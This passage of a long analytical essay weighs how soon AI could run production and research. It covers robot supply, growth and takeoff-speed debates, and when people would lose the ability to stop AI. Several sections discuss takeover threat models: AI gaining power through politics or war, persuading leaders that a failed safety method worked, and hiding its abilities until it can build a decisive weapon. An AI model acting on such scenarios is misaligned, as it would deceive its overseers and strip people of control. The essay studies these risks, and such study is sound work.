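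Passing the 25% test doesn't guarantee parity, though. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress with people and AI together, 80 with AI alone and 90 with people alone. Removing the people reduces progress by 20%, but removing the AI reduces it by only 10%, so the people still matter more. This could happen if people and AI were good at the same things and the laboratory was short of something else, such as computing power.

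Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) instead uses a 5% threshold for full automation. It also defines parity more precisely, comparing the loss of all the people with a return to the AI of 2020, so ordinary software stays in place. Its forecasts for the two milestones are close, at 30% for parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and about 26% for full automation, which is stricter.

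AI research could pass all three stages without giving AI control of production, since a laboratory with no human researchers would still need human electricians. Cotra argues that automating AI research leads to automating production. After research supremacy, she expects AI systems to learn new skills, including robotics, mining and chip making, from far less data than they need today. Automating production would then mainly require building enough machines and installing AI in enough places.

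Adequacy in AI production would not make AI self-sufficient. If there were 10 million AI chips and each lasted five years, keeping the number steady would take 2 million new chips a year. Factories that made 200,000 a year without people would be adequate, but the AI population would shrink towards extinction. Supremacy is far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by then people would be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable result, and every country would depend on an automated military, so AI could easily take over if it wanted to.

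Redwood Research brings military force into the definition earlier. Its "AI stack + conflict parity" covers the industries that maintain AI and everything needed to win wars, including strategy, logistics and weapons research. This definition is more relevant to who could stop AI, because a government trying to regain control might have to fight for it.

### AI in charge of human hands

Self-sufficiency may be too strict a test, since Cotra herself accepts that AI could rule while people still did some of the physical work. How many people AI would need therefore matters, and Cotra and Lee disagree about that too.

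Cotra's example of a society run by AI through cameras and earpieces had a thousand unskilled people, but Lee thought it would take tens of millions. He argued that if a thousand people were enough, AI could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them.

Cotra then said she was imagining millions of robots, with perhaps a few thousand people doing the remaining odd jobs, as in today's most automated factories. Lee still said no, arguing that robots might do 99% of a job, but someone has to be there for the other 1%, and the jobs are scattered around the world. A worker in Taiwan can't free a jammed machine in a Chilean mine, climb a telephone pole in Ohio or crawl under a house to connect a cable. Lee wasn't sure whether this work would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

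Part of the disagreement is about timing. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, about the number Lee gives for his directed society, but she expects that number to shrink as automation spreads. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, AI could need only a small group of coerced people or willing defectors. Lee's argument about geography seems strong against a total that low, at least while AI depends on anything like today's supply chains.

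Even a continued need for Lee's forty million workers may protect people less than it appears to, because that is only about half of one percent of humanity. If AI supplied all the expertise, almost any healthy adult could do the work, and the other 99.5% could refuse without stopping production. People would have more leverage where a task had to happen in one place and everyone nearby refused, or where workers still knew something the AI did not.

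*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) treats AI-directed human labour as a normal stage of economic growth, without assuming that anyone has seized power. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would watch them work, advise them in real time, redesign factories and coordinate large projects. People would move into physical jobs because their thinking would no longer be worth paying for. This stage requires better AI but not better robots, so it could come well before automated factories.

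Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output might rise about tenfold. Roughly twofold would come from bringing ordinary workers up to the standard of the best, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. These multiply to twelve, which they round down. The figures are guesses based mainly on how much pay and productivity differ between workers and between firms today, and the whole paper is presented as a rough research note. Many good firms may well be good for reasons that can't be copied by instructing workers through an earpiece.

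If the estimate were right, switching off the AI would cut physical output by about 90%, to roughly today's level. People live on that much now, but by then they might no longer know how to produce even that. A workforce that had followed spoken instructions for twenty years might have very little idea how the factory worked.

### Why the power to stop matters most

The window is meant to measure how long people can still change course, so it should close when they lose that ability. Closing it when AI makes most business decisions would be too early, because people could still overrule the AI, as Andon Labs can overrule Luna. But if the window stayed open until AI no longer needed human workers, it could close too late. AI might already be indispensable while tens of millions of people still worked for it, and they might have no realistic way to refuse. AI therefore has practical control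 when it manages most production and people have no bearable way to stop it.

This differs from what Cotra calls "unrecoverable loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside any human control and could survive a highly coordinated attempt by the US military to destroy or recapture them. A group of AI systems might achieve that without running any factories. AI systems can also have practical control of production when the military could quickly destroy every data centre, if doing so would cause the country to starve.

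A weakness of this endpoint is that what counts as "bearable" depends on the circumstances. Countries accept losses in wartime that would bring down a government in peacetime, and a population that feared for its survival might accept very large ones. People could also overestimate or underestimate how much they would lose by switching AI systems off, and might not find out until they tried.

Governments and firms could learn some of this in advance. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, recommends that large companies let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. This would estimate A in the notation used for the glass industry. To estimate H, a company could have its staff run one warehouse or power station without AI for a week. If they could do it this year but not two years later, the window would be closing for that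 business, even if the AI had not improved.

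## How long could it take AI to run production?

Cotra thinks AI will probably be able to run its own production within ten years. Lee's median forecast is fifty years. Both forecasts are for self-sufficient AI, which would need no people. Practical control of production is easier to reach, so the window could close sooner than either forecast implies.

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI might be self-sufficient within five years, and that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep running for centuries. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years at under 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

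They disagree more about the supply of robots than about AI's intelligence. Lee said on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubted there would be enough robots to put those abilities to use. He has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, and in his experience anything physical takes longer than people expect.

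Cotra's essay in Planned Obsolescence describes the six milestones on the way to AI running production. The two parity dates in the table are her medians, as Redwood Research reports them. The dates for AI production adequacy and supremacy follow from the order of the stages.

| Milestone | Cotra's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | by about 2028 |
| AI research parity | early 2030 |
| AI research supremacy | by about early 2031 |
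| AI production adequacy | before mid-2032 |
| AI production parity | mid-2032 |
| AI production supremacy | after mid-2032 |

Cotra expects production parity to follow research parity so closely because automated research would produce AI that learns physical jobs quickly. Redwood Research's medians are later, at early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also covers winning wars.

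Cotra's median dates for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart, but Redwood Research warns that this gap overstates the wait between them. Suppose that reaching research parity takes two years with 60% probability and ten years with 40%, and that the step from there to production parity independently has the same odds. The median for each step is two years. But the chance that both steps take two years is only 36%, so the median time to production parity is twelve years. Subtracting the medians would give a ten-year wait between the milestones, when the median wait is two. Subtracting a median date for mass job losses from a median date for AI control would be the same mistake when estimating the window.

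Redwood's forecast dates also mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI. They cover the case where people make little use of the window, so they can't show that acting during it would be futile.

### Hands and repairs

Humanoid robots can already walk, dance and pick things up, but they do little useful work, and Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Lee thinks the problem is their bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it, which he thinks is much harder for a machine than dancing. Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they lack the data to teach a robot touch. Others reply that robots may not need humanlike touch, just as self-driving cars use radar and lidar (laser range-finding) to make up for cameras that are worse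 than eyes.

Cotra suspects that robots' software is a bigger problem than their hardware. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful almost at once. She isn't certain, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows; otherwise, someone would still have to invent one.

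Poor hands may not hold robots back for long in most jobs. Lee himself thinks that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after engineers had fitted machines with bigger knobs. Epoch AI notes that warehousing and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has achieved precise work with simple grippers. Hands therefore seem more likely to delay automation of the last few tasks than deployment of the first few million robots. That delay would matter a great deal for AI's self-sufficiency but less for its practical control, because people could do the fiddly work on AI's instructions.

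Lee's point about durability seems stronger. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. His example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. Lee saw them at George Mason University, thought they worked well and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins all contributed.

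Cotra doesn't answer this point directly. Robots could presumably repair one another, but only if the repairs took less time than the robots spent working. A robot that ran for a week and then took another robot ten days to repair would not be useful. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, seems to recognise the difficulty. It told Global Times that building a prototype, designing for mass production and maintaining robots over the long term are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

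### Factories and parts

If a good robot existed, companies would still have to build the factories to make it. Epoch AI estimates that a new plant would take six to nine months in China if money were no object and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant is quicker in the West. Ford took eight to ten months to switch its Louisville factory from petrol to electric vehicles. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would require around 40,000 construction workers, and running them would require 40,000 to 120,000 people. None of these numbers is very large for the car industry.

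The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current world supply would cap output at about 500,000 humanoids a year even if humanoid makers got all of it. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Epoch expects supply to grow, but better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) per hand, and if other makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

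Epoch then asks what would happen if robots became capable of most manual work and demand exploded at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. These estimates assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, so they may be too low if AI can do that job better.

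Wartime industry offers some support for such rates. American output of fighter planes grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during mobilisation. But synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become an industry despite heavy government funding.

### Know-how and scattered sites

Lee's thought experiment about vanished chip workers suggests that AI might lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on those workers' tasks before it has to do without the workers, because automating the tasks is profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it can comb through the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

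Lee questions whether the training would be very profitable. Chip makers have probably automated most of the routine work, and they keep people mainly to deal with machines that break. Replacing those people would save their salaries but might not make the factory any faster. Cotra and Collier reply that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can make, and attempts to move production to America run into a shortage of trained staff. This reply seems persuasive, and it means that the shortage of experts gives companies a reason to copy the experts' knowledge, though it also makes that knowledge hard to copy.

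Cotra's first answer, though, holds only if the experts are still working while AI learns from them. If they retired early or refused to take part, AI would have to rely on trial and error, which is slow when each mistake may ruin a batch of chips.

For the scattered jobs that Lee describes, in mines, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces, he expects companies to use specialised machines for most of each job and hire people for the rest. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and a person can carry parts to it. On this view, a country could have very advanced robots for decades and still need people almost everywhere.

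Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work, by analogy with the history of software. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with methods specific to each. Then language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, from one broad set of training data. She thinks physical automation will follow the same path, from looms and factory arms through self-driving cars to machines that can do almost anything. The comparison supports her view but is incomplete, because language models could learn from the internet's text, and nobody has a comparable record of how physical tasks feel, such as freeing a jammed conveyor belt.

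### Counting the robots

The number of years needed to reach a given output depends on how often output doubles:

years = doubling time × log₂(output needed ÷ output now)

In their discussion, Cotra mentions output of 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If that doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year in about 13 years. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. The two largely agree about how fast production could grow, but they disagree about whether a robot good enough to count as that prototype exists yet.

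Output has grown since then. The market research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 humanoid robots installed in 2025, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. Makers shipped more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expected the year's total to pass 50,000. A rise from 16,000 to 50,000 in a year would mean that output was doubling about every seven months.

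Few of these robots do work that would help keep an AI industry running. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, research and data collection, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, according to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026). Much of the recent growth has come from shops, transport and amusement parks, and one Chinese theme park group expects to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year. If manufacturing and logistics kept their combined 18% share throughout 2026, they would receive about 9,000 humanoids.

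| Output now (per year) | Output needed (per year) | Doublings | Years, doubling every 12 months | Years, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, Cotra's figure | 100 million | 13.3 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 50,000, all humanoids in 2026 | 100 million | 11.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 9,000, factory and warehouse humanoids in 2026 | 100 million | 13.4 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| 50,000 | 1 million | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
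| 50,000 | 52 million | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

If the starting figure were five times higher, yearly doubling would reach the target only a little over two years sooner, and counting only robots in factories and warehouses would cancel that gain. The number of robots needed matters much more. If one million were enough and each lasted a year, factories would have to make a million replacements a year, a rate they could reach in about four years, or two at the faster pace. But if each robot lasted only a week, factories would have to make 52 million a year, which would cancel most of the time saved by needing fewer robots. This is why Lee's concern about elbow motors that wear out within a week matters so much.

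A million humanoids might not be enough. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size. But robotic arms could do some of the work, and factories already make about 570,000 of them a year.

The six-month column also looks too optimistic as a path to 100 million. Output would pass 25 million a year by the end of 2030, well above the level that Epoch AI thinks would take unusual luck to reach. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, is more cautious, expecting about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million by 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). That is a doubling every 16 months, which would bring output to 100 million a year around 2040 if it continued.

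Even current shipment numbers are uncertain. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026 and Counterpoint counted 22,000, but World Journal also reports a Chinese industry group's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. Starting from the group's figure would shorten the wait by about one doubling time.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, which should move him somewhat towards Cotra's view. But he also wanted to see robots get cheaper and easier to repair, and theme parks don't test either very hard. A better test will come in 2027. Counterpoint once forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would make up 72% of that year's humanoid installations, but in late 2026 factories and warehouses were still mostly trying them out.

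Robot counts would miss one of the routes Cotra has in mind. She thinks very intelligent AI might skip large robots and direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that something like this may be possible but thinks it could take decades. He compares it with flight, where engineers can build airliners but still can't build a bird that lands on a branch.

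### When robots build robots

Epoch's production estimates mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains why this feedback loop could eventually matter more than anything else. Today, a company that doubles its machines but can't double its workers gets much less than double the output. If the workers are robots, the company can double both, then use the added output to expand its workforce again.

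How fast production would grow depends on the economic model used. 80,000 Hours cites work by Epoch in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each make the economy grow by 30% a year, doubling it about every 2.6 years. Growth could be faster if AI also invented better machines. The ultimate limit is how long it takes to build a complete set of solar panels, chip factories and robots, which nobody knows.

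80,000 Hours also suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots. That estimate leaves out the supply of parts. According to Epoch's figures, today's reducer supply would equip half a million robots. Converting the assembly lines might take less than a year, but reducer production would have to grow two-hundredfold to meet even the lower estimate.

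*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, projects much slower growth on average. It compares two extreme scenarios between 2025 and 2045. In one, AI only ever assists people, while in the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers and multiply freely. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average, and by 2045 it is about three times as large. Its average growth of 4 to 6% a year would be remarkable for a rich country but is far below 30%.

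The average hides large differences between simulations. Growth is at least 25 percentage points faster than with assistive AI in simulations where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce by 2045, but partial replacement brings much smaller gains. If this is right, production might change fairly slowly for years and then very quickly once few people were left in research. But Sytsma presents both scenarios as bounds, not predictions, and assumes the agents have already been made safe. The model can show what happens if AI replaces people, but not when AI will be able to replace them.

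### Firms that change slowly

A firm can't benefit from a capable machine until it has worked out how to use it. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology treats AI as a transformative but normal technology, not as superintelligence. If that is right, firms will probably adopt AI much as they adopted earlier machines, one process at a time and with people in charge.

There are good reasons to expect delays. The *‘tech economics’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website argues that existing firms are so thoroughly built around human workers that they must redesign their processes before they can benefit much from automation. Lee points to the self-driving car company Waymo, whose software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago. The time needed to handle the rest was very hard to predict. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run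 them.

Cotra accepts that much of the economy may be slow to adopt AI but thinks the AI industry will be an exception. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry is lightly regulated, likes new technology and is already trying to automate its own research. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could buy the supplier or start doing the same work itself.

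So far, vertical integration hasn't solved the industry's most important bottleneck, chip manufacturing. Google designs its own AI chips but, as Cotra notes, TSMC is still the bottleneck for making them. Buying a mine would be easier than matching TSMC, but the mine would still have to be automated. Two years seems reasonable for offices and data centres but too short for everything upstream of them. That timeline also barely covers food, transport or housing, which AI would have to direct before it controlled most production.

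80,000 Hours considers several reasons to expect slow change. Electric light transformed daily life, but people stopped buying more once every home had it, and AI might level off in the same way. Financial markets don't seem to expect faster growth, and most economists are sceptical of it. 80,000 Hours replies that economists usually model AI as a tool that complements workers, and that a robot which could really replace a worker would lead to explosive growth in almost any standard model. That reply is reasonable if such a robot is built, but Lee doubts that one will be.

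Adoption might not stay slow. The Gwern directory adds that crises can cause sudden jumps in the use of existing technologies, because they force firms to abandon old habits. A recession or a war could do this with AI. Disruption might then become visible only as firms handed over much more of their production, so the window would start later and end sooner.

### Short, medium and long windows

The length of the window also depends on when disruption becomes visible. The table uses the end of 2026 for anyone who counts that year's public alarm and votes on data centres as visible disruption, and the start of 2030 as an illustrative date for mass job losses. It uses three events as possible dates for AI control.

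| Window | Event | Date | From end of 2026 | From start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Cotra's production parity | mid-2032 | about 5.5 years | about 2.5 years |
| Medium | Cotra's self-sufficient AI | early 2036 | about 9 years | about 6 years |
| Long | AI could direct human workers, on Lee's view | mid-2060s or earlier | up to 40 years | up to 36 years |

The short window assumes that by the time AI reached parity, people could no longer manage without it, but parity alone doesn't guarantee that. The fastest forecasts would leave even less time. 80,000 Hours describes a camp that expects steady progress, then an explosion in AI capabilities lasting 3 to 12 months, with industry accelerating afterwards. The explosion could come before much unemployment appears.

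The medium window applies if AI improves quickly but robots, parts and factories take most of a decade to catch up. 80,000 Hours describes a camp that expects slower change, with research, technology and industry accelerating together over 5 to 20 years, which would give people longer to notice. In *A 2032 takeoff story*, a scenario posted on LessWrong, AI is the top social issue and unemployment is 7 to 8% before AI systems become superhuman programmers in 2032. That much unemployment would pass the Free Systems threshold for a backlash while people still did most physical work.

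Lee's median for AI self-sufficiency falls in the 2070s, but he thinks AI could in theory direct human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them. The window could therefore close by the mid-2060s or earlier, so the table doesn't use his median for the long window. Lee also gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. Even then, AI could still take control of production through human workers, unless they refused to follow its instructions, so this isn't the chance that the window stays open for ever.

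## Could the chance to act be lost before the disruption is visible?

People could lose their chance to change course long before AI controls production, and perhaps before most of them notice that anything is wrong. Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before the world economy starts to grow noticeably faster than usual.

Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but probably from different advances and after different delays. To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms. An AI system could gain political power without most of those steps. Kokotajlo therefore thinks that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why the advances and the delays should match.

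### How control could go first

Some of Kokotajlo's scenarios involve an AI system taking power through politics or war. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace clerks, but a political faction might find it cheap. Conquest can also be quick. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many new technologies take to spread.

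An AI system could win by neutralising the people who would have stopped it, without conquering anyone. Kokotajlo describes these people as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. If the method for making an AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to convince those in power that it had worked. Plenty of respected people would probably already be saying that it had.

In other scenarios, people cause most of the harm. A company or government that dismissed the risks could use its AI to win the argument about them, or persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people couldn't agree on a response. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, which would limit economic growth without limiting the danger. Kokotajlo adds that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, but none can speed up the world economy.

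Finally, AI research might move too fast for the economy to keep up. By the time companies had deployed one generation of AI widely enough to raise growth, researchers might have built several better ones, and one of those could end human control.

Kokotajlo says his arguments aren't conclusive and that the point of no return could come when growth speeds up, or years later. He considers the objection that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that faster growth might require automating 30% of human tasks, an illustrative figure, and that by then AI could probably do at least one of the things that would end human control. This reply depends on how hard those things are for AI to do.

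Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, answered that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo still thought the point of no return had passed before observers could have recognised the change, but he conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought.

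The precedent also shows why economic growth is a poor measure of visible disruption. The people Cortés conquered could tell something was wrong without economic statistics. In one of Kokotajlo's own scenarios, the point of no return comes before growth speeds up, but everyone is already alarmed by how profitable weaker AI systems have become. People in that scenario might have years to act. His argument counts much more strongly against a plan that waits for mass unemployment, because job losses on that scale depend on the same slow deployment as growth.

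### Four years or one

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to transform the economy before it becomes powerful enough to end human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump to AI that destroys humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts their long dispute. "Takeoff" here means the change from AI with modest effects to AI that remakes the world.

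Christiano predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If output doubles in T years, then

annual growth = 2^(1/T) − 1

| Time for world output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years, roughly the recent rate | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because anyone who can build a world-changing machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. The worse version would still be very useful, so companies would sell it and the economy would grow. Most technologies have improved this way. If AI does too, governments will see growth of around 19% a year while they can still test weaker systems and prepare for stronger ones. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff roughly a one in three chance.

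Yudkowsky replies that even if AI improves smoothly, the economy might not show it. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, but an AI trying to destroy humanity wouldn't wait for their approval. An AI could also hide its abilities. Suppose it had an IQ of 200, needed 800 to build a decisive weapon, and doubled its IQ every six months. Its best plan would be to do unimpressive work for a year, so economic growth would look disappointing just before the disaster.

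He also doubts that AI will improve smoothly. He points out that no slightly worse atomic bomb destroyed a tenth of a city the year before Hiroshima, and that chimpanzees, whose brains are rather like ours, haven't got a tenth of the way to building a spaceship. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential, whereas AI companies are constantly looking for useful abilities and should find them as early as they can. This seems a good answer to the chimpanzee example, but it doesn't rule out discoveries that nobody knows how to approach gradually.

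Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about AI that improves AI. Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at this before it is great at it. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 others on average and explodes if it produces 1.001. On his view, the mediocre stage might last a month or less. Astral Codex Ten mostly sides with Christiano, pointing out that interns can do much of a laboratory's work but a brilliant professor is still needed for the rest.

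The mediocre stage has already lasted longer than a month, which favours Christiano. But the four-year doubling hasn't started, because world output is still growing by only about 3% a year and doubling in four years takes about 19%. If world output doubled during 2032 alone, Christiano's prediction would require a four-year doubling that began by the start of 2028. People who expect transformative AI in the early 2030s should therefore soon be able to tell whether he was right.

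### A gradual takeoff with little warning

Even if Christiano is right, people could still have very little time. The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI might improve gradually and still barely affect GDP until it was almost transformative. A reply to the post gives a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table fills in the steps, holding human output at 100.

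| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the four years before year 0. It would fully double, meeting Christiano's condition, if human output grew by even a third of a percent a year. But growth looks ordinary in the first of those four years and reaches 7% only two years before the one-year doubling begins. If the point of no return came in year 0 and governments needed two years to respond, they would have to start as soon as they saw the 7% figure.

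The model leaves out a lot, including job losses. But a more detailed forecast from 2023 also describes a gradual but short takeoff. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that much more capable AI will follow within another year. This timeline covers only what AI can do, so if firms took three years to adopt it, job losses from the early systems would arrive at about the same time as AI that could do every job.

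### Would a labour revolt come too late?

Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that their plan to win a ban through anger over job losses might work too late. Their answer relies on investors demanding profitable products, which would lead to rapid automation before AI threatens human survival.

AI companies need a great deal of money, but investors fund them for their expected profits, so a company that seemed close to building superhuman AI could raise money without having replaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred accept something like this elsewhere in the paper, when they argue against banning only the deployment of AI and warn that investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end. Investors willing to do that might also keep funding a company through a few years of slow sales.

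AI products can also make money without causing a revolt. A programmer might pay for an AI assistant that helps her get more done, and still keep her job. The money to build a dangerous model could come from a government that wants a military advantage rather than from investors.

Their answer also fits badly with the rest of their strategy. They say workers will unite across borders only if automation comes as a sudden shock. If it comes gradually, new jobs have time to appear, elites can calm people with small concessions, and those who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not learning new skills. But a company that releases a slightly better product every few months will probably displace workers gradually. These frequent releases are supposed to make job losses come early enough, but they could also make the losses too gradual to start a movement.

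Their evidence doesn't help much either. They note that firms have adopted AI slowly even though it can already do large parts of office work, and they take this to mean that automation could safely go faster. But slow adoption is also what we would expect if capability were advancing faster than the labour backlash.

Sterri and Skjelbred's best point is that well-founded expectations of automation could be enough to mobilise workers before they lose their jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that a third of the organisations surveyed expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, although large-scale losses hadn't shown up in overall employment. If firms say this openly, unions can act before the redundancies. So far, though, most people's fears about AI and jobs haven't become demands to restrict it, so a labour revolt could come in time but can't be counted on.

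### Inside the AI companies

At least one leading AI company now relies on AI much more than the wider economy does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. The company used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed, so the figure needs an outside check.

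Leading a quarter of the work doesn't mean that research goes much faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI in August, but not yet twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains part of the reason. Claude now produces so much code that people can't review it quickly enough, an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step leaves the slower steps in control of the pace. If AI cut a share p of the working time to nothing and left the rest unchanged, then

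speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

If Claude's 26% were a share of working time, eliminating that time would make research about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require eliminating half of all working time. The true speedup could be higher because AI can also help with work it doesn't lead, but the calculation shows how Claude could write most of the code without doubling the pace of research.

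Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how much each better model helps to build the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out when AI progress would speed up by itself, without any growth in the human workforce or computing power. They measure each link in the process as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

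a + (b × c) > 1

In simplified notation, a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities, and c is the effect of those abilities on discovering algorithms. If a were 0.4, b 0.8 and c 0.5, the total, a + bc, would be 0.8 and progress would gradually slow. If AI became twice as useful for research, c would rise to 1, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

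Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, compounding gains of 9% would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times for gains of 15%. They consider their 9% estimate very uncertain and think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Acceleration could also stall if AI lacked good judgement about what to try or if companies ran short of computing power for experiments.

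They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might get much better at improving AI without getting much better at other economically valuable work. A company could then make extraordinary progress that few people outside noticed. This wouldn't necessarily bring the point of no return closer, because an AI that could only write better training code would struggle to manipulate a government. Narrow progress would be dangerous if it suddenly produced broad abilities.

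Self-sustaining acceleration could begin without anyone noticing, even inside the company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the process with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number depends on how much an improvement in AI boosts later research relative to how much harder further progress becomes. If it is above 1, small improvements multiply from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, their effects fade.

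This is close to Yudkowsky's chain reaction, but in Burtsev's model nothing dramatic happens when the reproduction number passes 1. Suppose, using his formula with invented numbers, that it rose to 1.1, improvements took six months to feed back into research, and the effect of an improvement would fade at a rate of 100% a year without feedback. The effect of a small improvement would then take more than ten years to double, and observers would see ordinary progress. Observers could also wrongly conclude that the number had passed 1, because more money and computing power can produce rapid progress even when it is below 1.

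Burtsev's model therefore supports Yudkowsky's worry about missing the start but makes a sudden explosion look less likely. If the number rose only slightly above 1, people would have time to react, though they might not know they needed to. The crossing would be harder to detect if companies learned from one another, because the industry as a whole could pass 1 while each company, measured separately, stayed below it.

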